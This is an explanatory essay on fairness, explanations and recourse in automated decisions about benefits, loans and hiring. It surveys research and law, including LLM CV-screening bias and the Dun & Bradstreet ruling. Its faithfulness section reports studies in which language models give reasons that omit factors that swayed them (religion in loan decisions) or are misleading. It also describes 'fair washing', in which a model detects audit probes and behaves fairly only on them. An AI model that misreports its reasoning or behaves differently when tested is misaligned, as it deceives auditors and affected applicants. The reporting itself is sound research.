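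Decisions also shape the data for the next model. Suppose the benefits office covers two districts, and 10% of claims are ineligible in both. Last year it investigated 60 claims in the north and 40 in the south, and found 6 and 4 ineligible ones. If it now divides its 100 investigations in proportion to what it found, it will again investigate 60 claims in the north and 40 in the south, and find 6 and 4. The north will look worse every year, although the rates are the same. If the office instead investigates only the district where it found more ineligible claims, it will never find another in the south. Reweighting the model by district might hide the problem for a while, but the new data would keep recreating it.

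Random checks would break this loop. If the office investigated 100 randomly chosen claims in each district, it would find about 10 ineligible claimants in each and see that the districts have similar rates. About 180 of the 200 claimants would be eligible people under no suspicion, so the check should be mild, such as a request for payslips. A lender can do something similar by approving a small random share of the applicants just below its threshold, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

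A correction fitted to last year's claimants may stop working if a large employer starts to pay irregularly or the government changes the rules for a benefit. People may also change their behaviour in response to the system. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows mathematically that equal error rates and equal predictive value can become compatible when people's behaviour depends on the decision rule. That is encouraging as theory, but it also means that the base rates behind a correction can change once the system is in use. The office would have to measure the gap before launch and again after each such change.

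### Language models that screen CVs

An employer that screens job applications with a language model usually didn't train the model, so it can't reweight the training data. The easiest correction is to tell the model in the prompt not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested such instructions on commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and on models whose internal workings can be inspected. The researchers gave the models CVs with cues to race and gender and compared how often each group would get an interview.

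Instructing language models to avoid bias had seemed to work in simple tests, but it stopped working when the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. The models also inferred race from clues such as the name of a college, and their written reasoning gave no sign of the bias. Where a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. By contrast, the language models that Wilson, Sim and colleagues measured for their hiring experiment had favoured White candidates for high-status jobs, so an employer can't assume it knows which groups its own tool favours.

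The researchers then edited the models internally. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared these lists for texts that differed in race or gender and found the directions in which the numbers shifted. While the model read a CV, they set its numbers to a neutral value along those directions. This cut the differences to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than one, even in settings unlike the simple examples used to find the directions. The models lost little general ability.

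This is better evidence for internal edits than for prompts, but an employer that rents a closed model can't edit it and has to rely on the developer. The test also measures something narrower than the three group measures do, namely whether the same CV gets the same treatment under a different name. A model that passes could still select far fewer women than men if the women's CVs differ, for instance because they list more career breaks. The models tested are more than a year old, so an employer should repeat the test on the model it uses, with its own job descriptions and instructions.

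### The sensitive data that detection needs

Calculating any of the group measures requires knowing who belongs to which group. Leaving ethnicity out of a system's inputs doesn't remove the bias, as Amsterdam found, and without records of ethnicity that bias can't be measured directly. Yet data protection law discourages organisations from holding the data they need to check for discrimination. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" such as ethnic origin, health and religion. Gender, age and nationality are not on the list, so bias on those grounds is legally easier to check.

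Asking jobseekers for consent is a poor solution to the problem in hiring. Keita (2025), in *Refining Regulation, Policy and Governance for More Effective Mitigation of Intersectional Discrimination*, reports from a panel debate that jobseekers have too little power to refuse a recruiter freely. FINDHR, a European research project on hiring discrimination, proposes multi-party computation instead. One organisation would hold the hiring decisions and another the applicants' ethnicity, and they could jointly calculate the selection rates without showing each other their data.

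The AI Act originally let only the providers (roughly, the developers) of high-risk systems process special categories of data to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July. It extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. They may use the data only if this is strictly necessary and the possible bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as happens with the investigations in the two districts.

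The conditions are strict. An organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, control who sees it, record why the data was necessary and share it with no other party. The ban on sharing could make it hard to give an outside auditor the raw data, but the auditor could still design tests for the organisation to run, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam.

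Article 4a gives deployers permission but imposes no duty on them. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias, but this obligation applies to systems that decide on jobs, credit and benefits only from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In the United States, the EEOC voted in July 2026 to scrap the EEO-1 report, in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex, and opened the plan to public comment (Morrissette, 2026, *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*). Without those counts, outsiders would find it harder to notice that a hiring tool had changed who gets hired.

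Article 4a also requires the organisation to delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This protects the people in the dataset, but it makes the bias harder to detect if it returns. An office that corrected an ethnic bias before launch and deleted the data would have to justify collecting such data again to check whether the correction had lasted.

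## Can a person find out why the system decided as it did?

The cleaner whose back pay triggered a flag wants to know why the system picked out her claim. The benefits office could give her four kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | What the office might tell her |
|---|---|
| The data used | We recorded €2,400 of income for March |
| The general logic | The system compares new claims with past ones that our investigators rejected |
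| The main factors | Your income in March raised your score the most |
| A counterfactual explanation | If your income in March had been €400 lower, we would not have flagged you |

All four could be true. The first is the most useful to her, because she knows the €2,400 was three months' wages. Most research has gone into the last two.

### The nearest case with a different result

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations, which a company could give people without revealing how its model works. In the paper's example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells her it would have offered the loan if she had earned £45,000.

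The method turns training around. In training, the data stay fixed while a program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the known outcomes. To find a counterfactual, the program keeps the model fixed and adjusts the person's data. Let x be her actual data, f the model and y′ the output she wants. The program looks for the altered data x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

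The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and the second is the distance between her real data and the altered version. The program repeats the search with a larger λ each time until the output is close enough to y′. To compare changes in income with changes in age, for example, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the median absolute deviation and adding up the results. The median absolute deviation measures how far people typically are from the median. Measuring distance this way tends to produce answers that change only a few facts.

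Suppose the lender also looks at debt. (These figures are invented.) It subtracts twice the applicant's debt from her income and lends if the result is at least £25,000. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £10,000 gets £10,000, so she falls £15,000 short. If the median absolute deviation is £10,000 for income and £5,000 for debt, she has at least three equally near ways to pass:

| Change | Distance |
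|---|---|
| Income rises to £45,000 | 1.5 |
| Debt falls to £2,500 | 1.5 |
| Income rises to £37,500 and debt falls to £6,250 | 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 |

If a lender tells a rejected applicant only that a higher income would have got her the loan, she won't learn that paying off debt would also have worked. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several counterfactuals. The applicant may still be unable to act on any of them.

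A crude distance measure can also produce impossible answers. Wachter and colleagues trained a small model to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. One answer was an earlier grade average below zero. Adjusting for how widely each fact varies made the grades plausible. For Black students, the nearest answers also changed their race to white, which showed that the model's predictions for them depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, since it describes only some of the facts the result depends on. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistics to be better than individual explanations at finding systematic bias.

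### Dividing the blame among the inputs

Feature attribution assigns each input a contribution to the result. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, both feed the model altered versions of the case and record how the output changes. LIME fits a simple formula to these outputs and reports each input's weight in that formula. SHAP starts from a baseline, such as the average applicant, and divides the difference between the baseline's score and this person's score among the inputs.

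The choice of baseline can change the main reason for a refusal, even when both calculations are correct. Suppose the lender's average applicant earns £35,000 and owes £3,000. Compared with this person, the refused applicant loses £5,000 because of her income and £14,000 because of her debt, so debt is the main reason. Suppose also that the average successful applicant earns £50,000 and owes £5,000. Compared with that person, the refused applicant loses £20,000 because of her income and £10,000 because of her debt, so income is the main reason.

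Explanation methods often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used them, and 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled that bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

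*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defends the methods by arguing that many of them calculate different quantities and so need not agree. On this view, a method is unstable only if repeated runs with the same settings rank the inputs differently. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help a refused applicant who doesn't know which settings the lender used. The lender could at least tell her whom it compared her with.

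### Accurate explanations that hide the mistake

A lender that can choose its baseline can also choose which reason to give. If debt is less embarrassing than postcode, it can pick a true counterfactual that mentions only debt. A developer can also deceive outright. Krishna and colleagues cite research showing that LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to "fair washing", in which a biased model gets an innocent-looking explanation. Because both methods test the model on artificial variants of a case, a dishonest developer could build a model that detects these variants and is unbiased only on them. An auditor who compares real decisions across groups would be harder to fool.

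An accurate explanation may still fail to reveal an error. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask whether counterfactuals give people enough information to demand that a decision be revoked, and conclude that counterfactuals are a poor way to detect errors in data or computation. The cleaner's counterfactual, for example, is accurate but doesn't mention the back pay.

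The counterfactual also wouldn't show whether a rule was unlawful. Suppose the law requires the office to spread back pay over the months in which people earned it, but the model doesn't do this. She would learn correctly from an explanation that the March income caused the flag. But she would need to know the law, or find an adviser who does, to see that the office was wrong to count all the back pay as March income.

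Huang and Grote propose letting people test their own counterfactuals on the model a limited number of times. The cleaner could enter the same wages spread over three months and see whether the flag disappears. This seems more useful than a single counterfactual the office chose, because she knows things about her wages that the office doesn't. The limit on tests would make it harder for others to copy the model or learn how to cheat it.

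### Do a language model's reasons match what drove its answer?

Language models can write reasons for their own decisions, and *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways these reasons can be unfaithful. An incomplete explanation omits a factor that influenced the decision, while an unsound one cites a factor that did not.

There is good evidence that a model's stated reasoning can omit facts that affected its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Their software varied one fact at a time in each application, then checked whether the decision changed and whether the model had cited that fact in its reasoning. Each model's decisions changed in response to at least one fact that it rarely cited. In one loan application, adding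 one sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The finances were identical, but the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as less important than good credit in the other.

Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. The other effects were also small, at most about six points, but no applicant could have discovered any of these effects from her own letter. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), which edited models internally to reduce hiring bias, also found neutral-sounding justifications for biased decisions.

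The evidence on unsound reasons is more mixed. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between possible answers to quiz questions and name what a rejected answer's profile lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. When the fact was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. In one set of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The result did not hold for three other models, or for the first three when they had six options instead of four. Larger models may do better, and choosing a film in a quiz is a very different task from judging a benefit claim.

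The best case for trusting these explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, used five models as the observers (some of them also among the 18), and measured

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

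If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%, the net reduction in their errors. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about its own reasoning.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation was that it was avoiding active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

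These results are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues. An explanation can describe a model's main criteria and still leave out a factor that changes 4% of decisions. An applicant who wants to know whether her debts mattered can learn something from it, but one who suspects religious discrimination can't count on it to mention religion, even if religion affected the decision.

An explanation can also be true but leave out other sufficient reasons for a refusal. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gave 20 language models the rules and facts behind refusals. One model correctly told a family that it had too many assets for public housing, but didn't mention that the family also owned a suitable home, which alone would have disqualified it. For refusals with several causes, 37% of the explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason cited nothing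 whose correction would have changed the result. The strongest models did much better, and most of the weaker ones improved when asked for every applicable rule.

An office can have a language model put another model's attributions into words instead of relying on the language model's account of itself. This is easier, but *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found that cheaper models made more mistakes. When the three most important factors for a student all pointed towards passing, two Mistral models wrongly presented some of them as risks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mostly avoided this mistake.

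### A refused €10 phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled what a company must tell someone who asks for an explanation under the GDPR. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer known as CK a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her what the GDPR calls "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency went to court, claiming that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

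The agency lost in the Austrian court in October 2019. It had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the court found this too little for her to understand the result. The agency then gave her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough.

CK challenged that decision in the Vienna administrative court. The court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should give CK the data it had used, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which people get the same value. The expert thought it should also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check this information. The court had particular reason to want a check because the score the agency had shown CK indicated very good credit, yet the actual assessment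 had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly enough for CK to understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Vienna court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The system's complexity did not excuse the agency from explaining. If the agency had produced two different assessments, it also had to explain the difference.

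A company also cannot refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret. It left CK's case to the Vienna court because, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it does not decide such disputes.

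The ruling is sensible about what a layperson can use, but a short explanation is hard to check. An accurate counterfactual for CK's good score would not have explained why the operator refused her. Someone with access to the formula and the records has to establish which assessment the operator received, and the procedure for trade secrets at least puts that material before an authority or a court. The process can also be slow, and in CK's case more than five years passed between the 2019 ruling in her favour and the European one.

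BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) deals with the similar right in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, warns that this right could become a formality. It wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they think they owe no explanation. People could then use what they learn to complain to a regulator. BEUC argues from the law and gives no figures on how often people request explanations or whether the answers help. But CK's case supports its demand that deployers give reasons when they refuse, since she won an order and still got nothing further.

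BEUC also hopes that explanations will reveal whether a system used biased data or lacked effective human oversight. Someone can learn from a letter explaining a decision whether a caseworker read her file, but not whether the system treats a group unfairly. Regulators would have to request that evidence.

### Should serious decisions require simple models?

One way to avoid disputed explanations is to use a model that people can follow directly, such as a short table of points or a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions. With the lender's rule about income and debt, for example, an applicant can repeat the calculation, and nobody has to approximate the model to explain it. People often can't follow complex models such as neural networks this way. But *The Right to Explanation* (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Thomas Wischmeyer's point that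 people can still learn about such a system by testing hypotheses on it, much as scientists study other opaque phenomena.

The main argument for complex models is that they are often more accurate, as Krishna and colleagues note, and people who are never wrongly refused don't need an explanation. Huang and Grote report the objection that demanding full explanations from software holds it to a higher standard than traditional decision-making, since a caseworker can't fully explain her hunches either. But an office can require her to apply a written rule and record which facts she relied on, and it is reasonable to require the same of software.

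Even a simple points table can be based on wrong data or predict the wrong thing. The hospital software would still have predicted the wrong thing if it had used a simple formula for cost. Amsterdam's Smart Check was unusually transparent but still biased. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes.

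The choice between a simple and a complex model should depend on how many errors each leaves uncorrected. Suppose the benefits office's existing complex model wrongly flags 450 eligible claimants, and a simple one would flag 500. If clearer explanations helped 30% of them get the error fixed, instead of 20%, the simple model would leave 350 errors uncorrected and the complex one 360. If the accuracy gap were larger, the complex model would leave fewer. An office can measure that gap before launch, so for decisions as serious as stopping someone's income, it should have to show that a complex model is clearly more accurate before using one.

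Language models can't meet a requirement for simplicity, but an office could limit what it uses them for. Arunkumar V recommends building explanations of eligibility decisions from the rules that produced them. A language model could read the cleaner's payslips and record which months the wages covered, and a written rule could then determine whether she qualifies. She could check both the recorded months and the rule.

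## Can a person get a better decision by changing their circumstances?

A refused applicant may accept that a lender has her facts right and still want to know what to do before she applies again. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned this search for algorithmic recourse into an optimisation problem. Let x be the facts the lender holds about her, a a change to those facts, and f the lender's model. A program looks for the a that minimises

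cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x).

A(x) is the set of changes that an applicant can feasibly make. It might exclude changes to her marital status, allow her level of education only to rise, and require her number of credit cards to be a whole number. Without such limits, a counterfactual explanation could include an impossible change, such as becoming younger. If no change in the set leads to approval, the program can prove this, at least for a linear model, which adds up weighted facts.

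Suppose a lender uses this linear model (the lender and its figures are invented):

score = 4 × income in units of €10,000 − 3 × open loans + years in current job.

It approves anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant earns €30,000, has two open loans and has spent two years in her job, so she scores 12 − 6 + 2 = 8. She has at least three ways to qualify, but if the lender raises the bar to 12 before she reapplies, none of them is enough:

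| Change | New score | If the bar is 10 | If the bar is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn €5,000 more | 10 | Approved | Refused |
| Stay two more years in the job | 10 | Approved | Refused |
| Close one loan | 11 | Approved | Refused |

The program's choice among these changes depends on how it measures difficulty. For audits, Ustun and colleagues use the largest shift in percentiles that a change requires. If €30,000 puts the applicant at the 40th percentile of income and €35,000 would put her at the 55th, the raise has a difficulty of 0.15. If two more years would move her from the 30th percentile of job tenure to the 50th, waiting has a difficulty of 0.20, so the program selects the raise. But she may have no control over her pay and may have enough savings to close a loan today. Ustun and colleagues therefore propose giving people a list of options, called a flipset. For one refused customer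 in their credit card data, one option was to raise the latest payment from nothing to $790.

### When one change brings others

The calculation so far treats income and years in the job as if they could change separately. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that real actions often change several facts at once. If the applicant earns €5,000 more by moving to a new employer, her years in the job drop to zero and her score is 14 − 6 + 0 = 8, the same as before. If she stays another year and gets a raise of only €2,500, she scores 13 − 6 + 3 = 10 and qualifies. A letter that mentions only income could lead her to change jobs without improving her score. Ustun and colleagues suggest adding a list of facts that must not change, or recommending slightly more than the minimum change.

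Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, include an action's side effects in the search. Their method needs a causal model, a set of equations for how each fact depends on the others. The program uses the person's current facts to work out what the equations don't explain about her, applies an action in the model, and recalculates everything the action affects. It looks for the easiest action that leads to approval after these effects.

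In one example, a lender approves people whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. If the program ignores the effect of salary on savings, its advice will be to raise her salary to $100,000 or her balance to $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, that accounts for $22,500 of her balance and leaves $2,500 unexplained. She then needs a raise of only $10,000 instead of $25,000. At a salary of $85,000, her balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000, and her total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000.

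Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on German credit records. For a 32-year-old man, the older approach's advice amounted to waiting six years, while the causal method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. For 50 people whom the models rated as risky, following advice that ignored causes took on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. These figures depend on the researchers' own measure of effort and on causal equations they fitted to the data.

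The method's main weakness is that it needs a causal model. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) notes that in practice this model is unknown, so researchers infer it from data using extra assumptions and look for actions that will work with high probability. A lender knows for certain that changing jobs resets an applicant's years in their current job, because that follows from the definition, but it knows much less about whether a training course would raise that applicant's pay.

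### When the lender changes the model

Advice can take years to follow, and lenders retrain their models regularly. Even retraining on the same data can invalidate the advice, according to earlier research reviewed in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025). The person's circumstances may change too. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) criticises existing methods for treating recourse as a single comparison, when the system judges the same person twice and unrecorded conditions may have changed in between. For example, the applicant who waits two years to gain two points might fall ill or lose overtime.

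One remedy is to recommend actions that would still work if the model changed somewhat. In the example, closing both loans gives a score of 14, which meets either threshold. The applicant has to do more to get this protection, whether or not the lender ever changes its model.

The lender, rather than the applicant, could bear the risk that the model changes. Barocas and colleagues describe a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the current model would reject them. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, suggest either giving advice an expiry date or borrowing the principle in European law that the milder rule applies. Under that principle, applicants who were told to reach a threshold of 10 would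 still need only 10 if it later rose to 12, and if it fell to 9, everyone would need only 9.

A promise with an expiry date seems the fairest of these arrangements, because the lender controls the model and the applicant doesn't. An unlimited promise would be harder to defend. If a recession made defaults more common and the lender tightened its criteria, the promise would still oblige it to lend to people who now have a high chance of failing to repay, which could hurt them as well as the lender. Only the organisation that makes the decision can give such a promise. An independent adviser can only warn that the rules may change.

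### People who can't qualify whatever they do

Some people who are refused can do nothing feasible to change the decision. Ustun and colleagues showed how an ordinary technical choice can cause this. They trained several models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers and varied a setting that makes a model use fewer facts. Accuracy barely changed, but some of the models relied so little on facts people could change that some customers had no way to get approved. The obstacle was a record of whether the customer had ever defaulted on a loan. A developer could replace it with a record of whether the customer had defaulted recently, which can change over time.

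Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, use reachable sets to identify people who cannot get a better decision by changing their circumstances. A person's reachable set contains every combination of facts about her that she could bring about through feasible actions. The developer runs the model on each combination, and if it refuses them all, she has no recourse. The test works with any type of model, as long as the facts take a limited number of values.

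The simplest example uses two facts about a loan applicant, whether they have applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both can change from no to yes but never back. The most accurate model refuses people for whom both are true, and they can't change that decision because they can't become younger or undo an application. Of the 42 such people in the example, 15 would have repaid the loan.

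The researchers then trained three types of model on each of three real credit datasets. In the home equity loan dataset, between 22% and 31% of the people the models refused had no feasible action. The range was 7% to 29% in a German dataset and 0.2% to 17% in the third. These figures understate how many people have no realistic way to qualify, because the researchers counted only limits that apply to everybody, such as being unable to get younger. So someone counted as having a feasible action even if it meant doubling her income.

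Common advice tools often told people to make changes they couldn't make. For one model of home equity loans, a tool called DiCE gave impossible advice to 42% of refused people. An earlier method by Ustun and colleagues did nearly as badly on another model, at 41%, because it could enforce limits on single facts but not on combinations. For example, a program might tell someone to lengthen her credit history by five years without getting any older. An applicant could waste months on such advice before noticing that she can't follow it.

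Developers can sometimes give more refused applicants a way to qualify with little loss of accuracy. Two of the home equity models were about equally accurate, but one left 31% of refused applicants with no way to qualify and the other left 22%. A lender could choose the second, though many refused applicants would still have no recourse.

Not every system should offer recourse. Kothari and colleagues note that a content moderation system should keep blocking a malicious user who alters superficial details. Loan applicants, by contrast, reasonably expect years of careful behaviour to eventually count in their favour.

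### Unequal costs

Two people may both be able to qualify, but one may need far more effort than the other. Ustun and colleagues tested how gaps in the training data affect that effort. They trained one model on 112,500 people and another on the same people without the 14,380 who were under 35, then set both to approve the same share of applicants. Under the full model, the median refused young adult had to move at least 14 percentiles on some fact to be approved. Under the model trained without young people, the figure was 66 percentiles. The two models differed much less for other age groups.

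Developers can train the model on the people it will judge, or at least measure how hard recourse is for them before launch, but differences between groups can remain. In German credit data, Ustun and colleagues found that the difficulty of recourse could differ between men and women with the same repayment outcome and similar predicted risk, although the model didn't use gender. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano mention research by Gupta and colleagues on equalising the average distance to approval across groups. That would help if distance in the model matched the effort people must make, but it often doesn't. A €5,000 raise is the same distance for everyone, but it may be out of reach for someone who works part-time to look after a parent.

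Using percentiles to measure the difficulty of a change has the same weakness. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano object that averages suit the majority but disadvantage people in unusual situations, who are often the worst off. They cite a Federal Reserve report that 46% of American adults could not cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something, which makes "pay off a loan" poor advice for them. *From Explanation to Recommendation*, a paper on ethical standards for recourse, argues for judging recourse by the capability approach, an ethical theory concerned with what people are actually able to do and be.

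More personal advice would need more personal information. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) adds individual limits to causal recourse. Hard limits rule actions out, and soft limits make some actions less attractive than others. The lender has to learn these limits, and Barocas and colleagues warn that collecting details of people's health, family and plans in order to respect their choices invades their privacy. Asking the applicant which options she would consider is less intrusive than buying data about her. An interactive tool like the one Huang and Grote propose would let her explore the options without explaining her reasons.

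### Raising the score without becoming a better borrower

The applicant could also close one of her loans with money from her brother. Her score would rise to 11, but she would owe the same amount, now to someone who doesn't report to the lender. Researchers call this gaming, as opposed to improvement, which makes a person more likely to repay. Ordinary recourse doesn't distinguish between the two, because its only criterion is whether the model's output will change. According to *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), the likely result is that models become less accurate, developers redesign them, and the advice keeps changing.

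König and colleagues analysed when advice remains valid after people have acted on it and the developer has retrained the model. In their example, a company's model predicts the ability of applicants for software jobs from whether they have a master's degree and how active they are on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree gives people skills, whereas GitHub activity is mostly a sign of skill, and free tools can fake it by posting automatic updates every day. If many rejected applicants use these tools, GitHub activity will stop predicting ability. A retrained model will then give it no weight, and the applicants will be rejected again.

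The remedy is improvement-focused recourse. Where standard methods look for the cheapest action that makes the *model* approve someone, this one looks for the cheapest action a for which

P(the person is qualified after a) ≥ t,

with t being the chance of success that the adviser aims for. It recommends only changes to causes of being qualified, such as a degree, and never to mere signs.

The researchers compared the methods in simulations. In one, based on real college admissions data, the share of advised applicants whom the retrained model accepted fell by nearly 80% for both counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, but didn't change for improvement-focused recourse. The size of the drop is weak evidence of what would happen in practice, because the researchers deliberately made the signs easier to change than the causes and assumed that refused applicants would follow the advice.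 But the result shows that modelling side effects, as Karimi and colleagues do, isn't enough, because a causal model can correctly predict that faking GitHub activity will raise someone's score.

Even advice to change a cause can fail. In an example constructed by König and colleagues, the refused applicants are less self-driven than others, a trait the company can't observe directly. They all get degrees, but fewer than one in five become qualified as a result, so the company sees more people with degrees who can't do the job. Once a fifth of its data comes from people who followed the advice, the retrained model refuses everyone with a degree and an active GitHub page, including people it would have accepted before. König and colleagues prove that this can't happen under certain assumptions about the hidden traits, and it didn't happen in their simulations. A company could eliminate the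 risk by dropping signs such as GitHub activity from the model, but its predictions might become much less accurate.

Gaming can also hurt the applicant. If she gets a loan by hiding a debt, she may be left with repayments she can't afford. Gaming is easier to defend when the model relies on something irrelevant or unfair. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the example of a Black jobseeker who changes his name so that employers will take his CV seriously.

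### Too many people following the same advice

Suppose a lender has money for only 100 loans a year, and this year exactly 100 applicants scored 10 or more. It tells the rejected applicants how to reach 10. Next year a similar group applies, along with 60 people who followed the advice and now qualify. With 160 qualified applicants for 100 loans, the lender must refuse 60 of them, even though the model hasn't changed and the advice was correct for each person individually.

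Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, proposes choosing who receives advice and what score they should aim for, while predicting how far the passing score will rise. In his experiments, giving each person a different target made the advice more likely to work but harder to follow. A single target for everyone generally gave a better balance between success and effort when the adviser accepted a low or medium success rate. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) treats the problem as sharing limited capacity, and measures how much people lose when the advice that is best for each of them can't work for all of them together.

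Better targets can reduce wasted effort, but if the number of loans is fixed, advice changes who gets one and not how many people are refused. Jabbari's approach also means that some refused people may get no advice, which is hard to justify to them. The lender could at least be honest about the odds and favour advice that is useful even if the second application fails. For example, paying off a loan saves interest whatever the lender decides, while staying in a bad job for two more years may bring no benefit if the application fails.

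Promising to honour old advice would not solve this either, because the lender could keep that promise to all 60 people only by finding more money or by refusing 60 others who would otherwise have got loans.

### The case for recourse and the case against

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano defend recourse by appealing to the way people plan. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better job, and the job to support her family, so a refusal upsets the whole plan. She can make a new one only if she knows what would lead to approval. Recourse is also valuable to people who never use it. Friendship is worth more than a single favour because a friend would help in many situations that may never arise. Similarly, a person who knows she could recover from a refusal can take on plans that would otherwise be too risky. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add that philosophers who start from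 human dignity can reach the same conclusion, since many accounts of dignity include the ability to direct one's own life.

A common objection is that recourse takes the decision for granted. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) use this to distinguish recourse from contestation in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano use "recourse" more broadly to include appeals, and their model letter includes an instruction to appeal for anyone who already meets the recommended conditions. This simple addition would have helped the cleaner with the back pay if her letter had included a question about whether her income was really below the limit in each month.

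Advice about what to change would do less for an applicant whom the system refused for a bad reason. Barocas and colleagues warn that if the decision depended largely on race or another fixed characteristic, advice about what is easiest to change could leave her believing that she caused the refusal. The lender could also tell her how to qualify for an expensive loan without mentioning what she would need to do for a cheaper one. Barocas and colleagues suggest requiring lenders to disclose how they generate their advice, and exploring a legal duty to give it in the applicant's best interests.

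The most serious objection to recourse is that it puts the work on the person who was refused. The people who need it most often have the least time and money, and different organisations may ask for incompatible things. For example, research universities may tell an academic to publish more, while small colleges tell her to teach more. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano raise this objection themselves and reply that society can offer recourse while also making people's lives less precarious. They add that the rich and well connected already have recourse, because they hire lawyers or call in favours, so the aim is to distribute it better.

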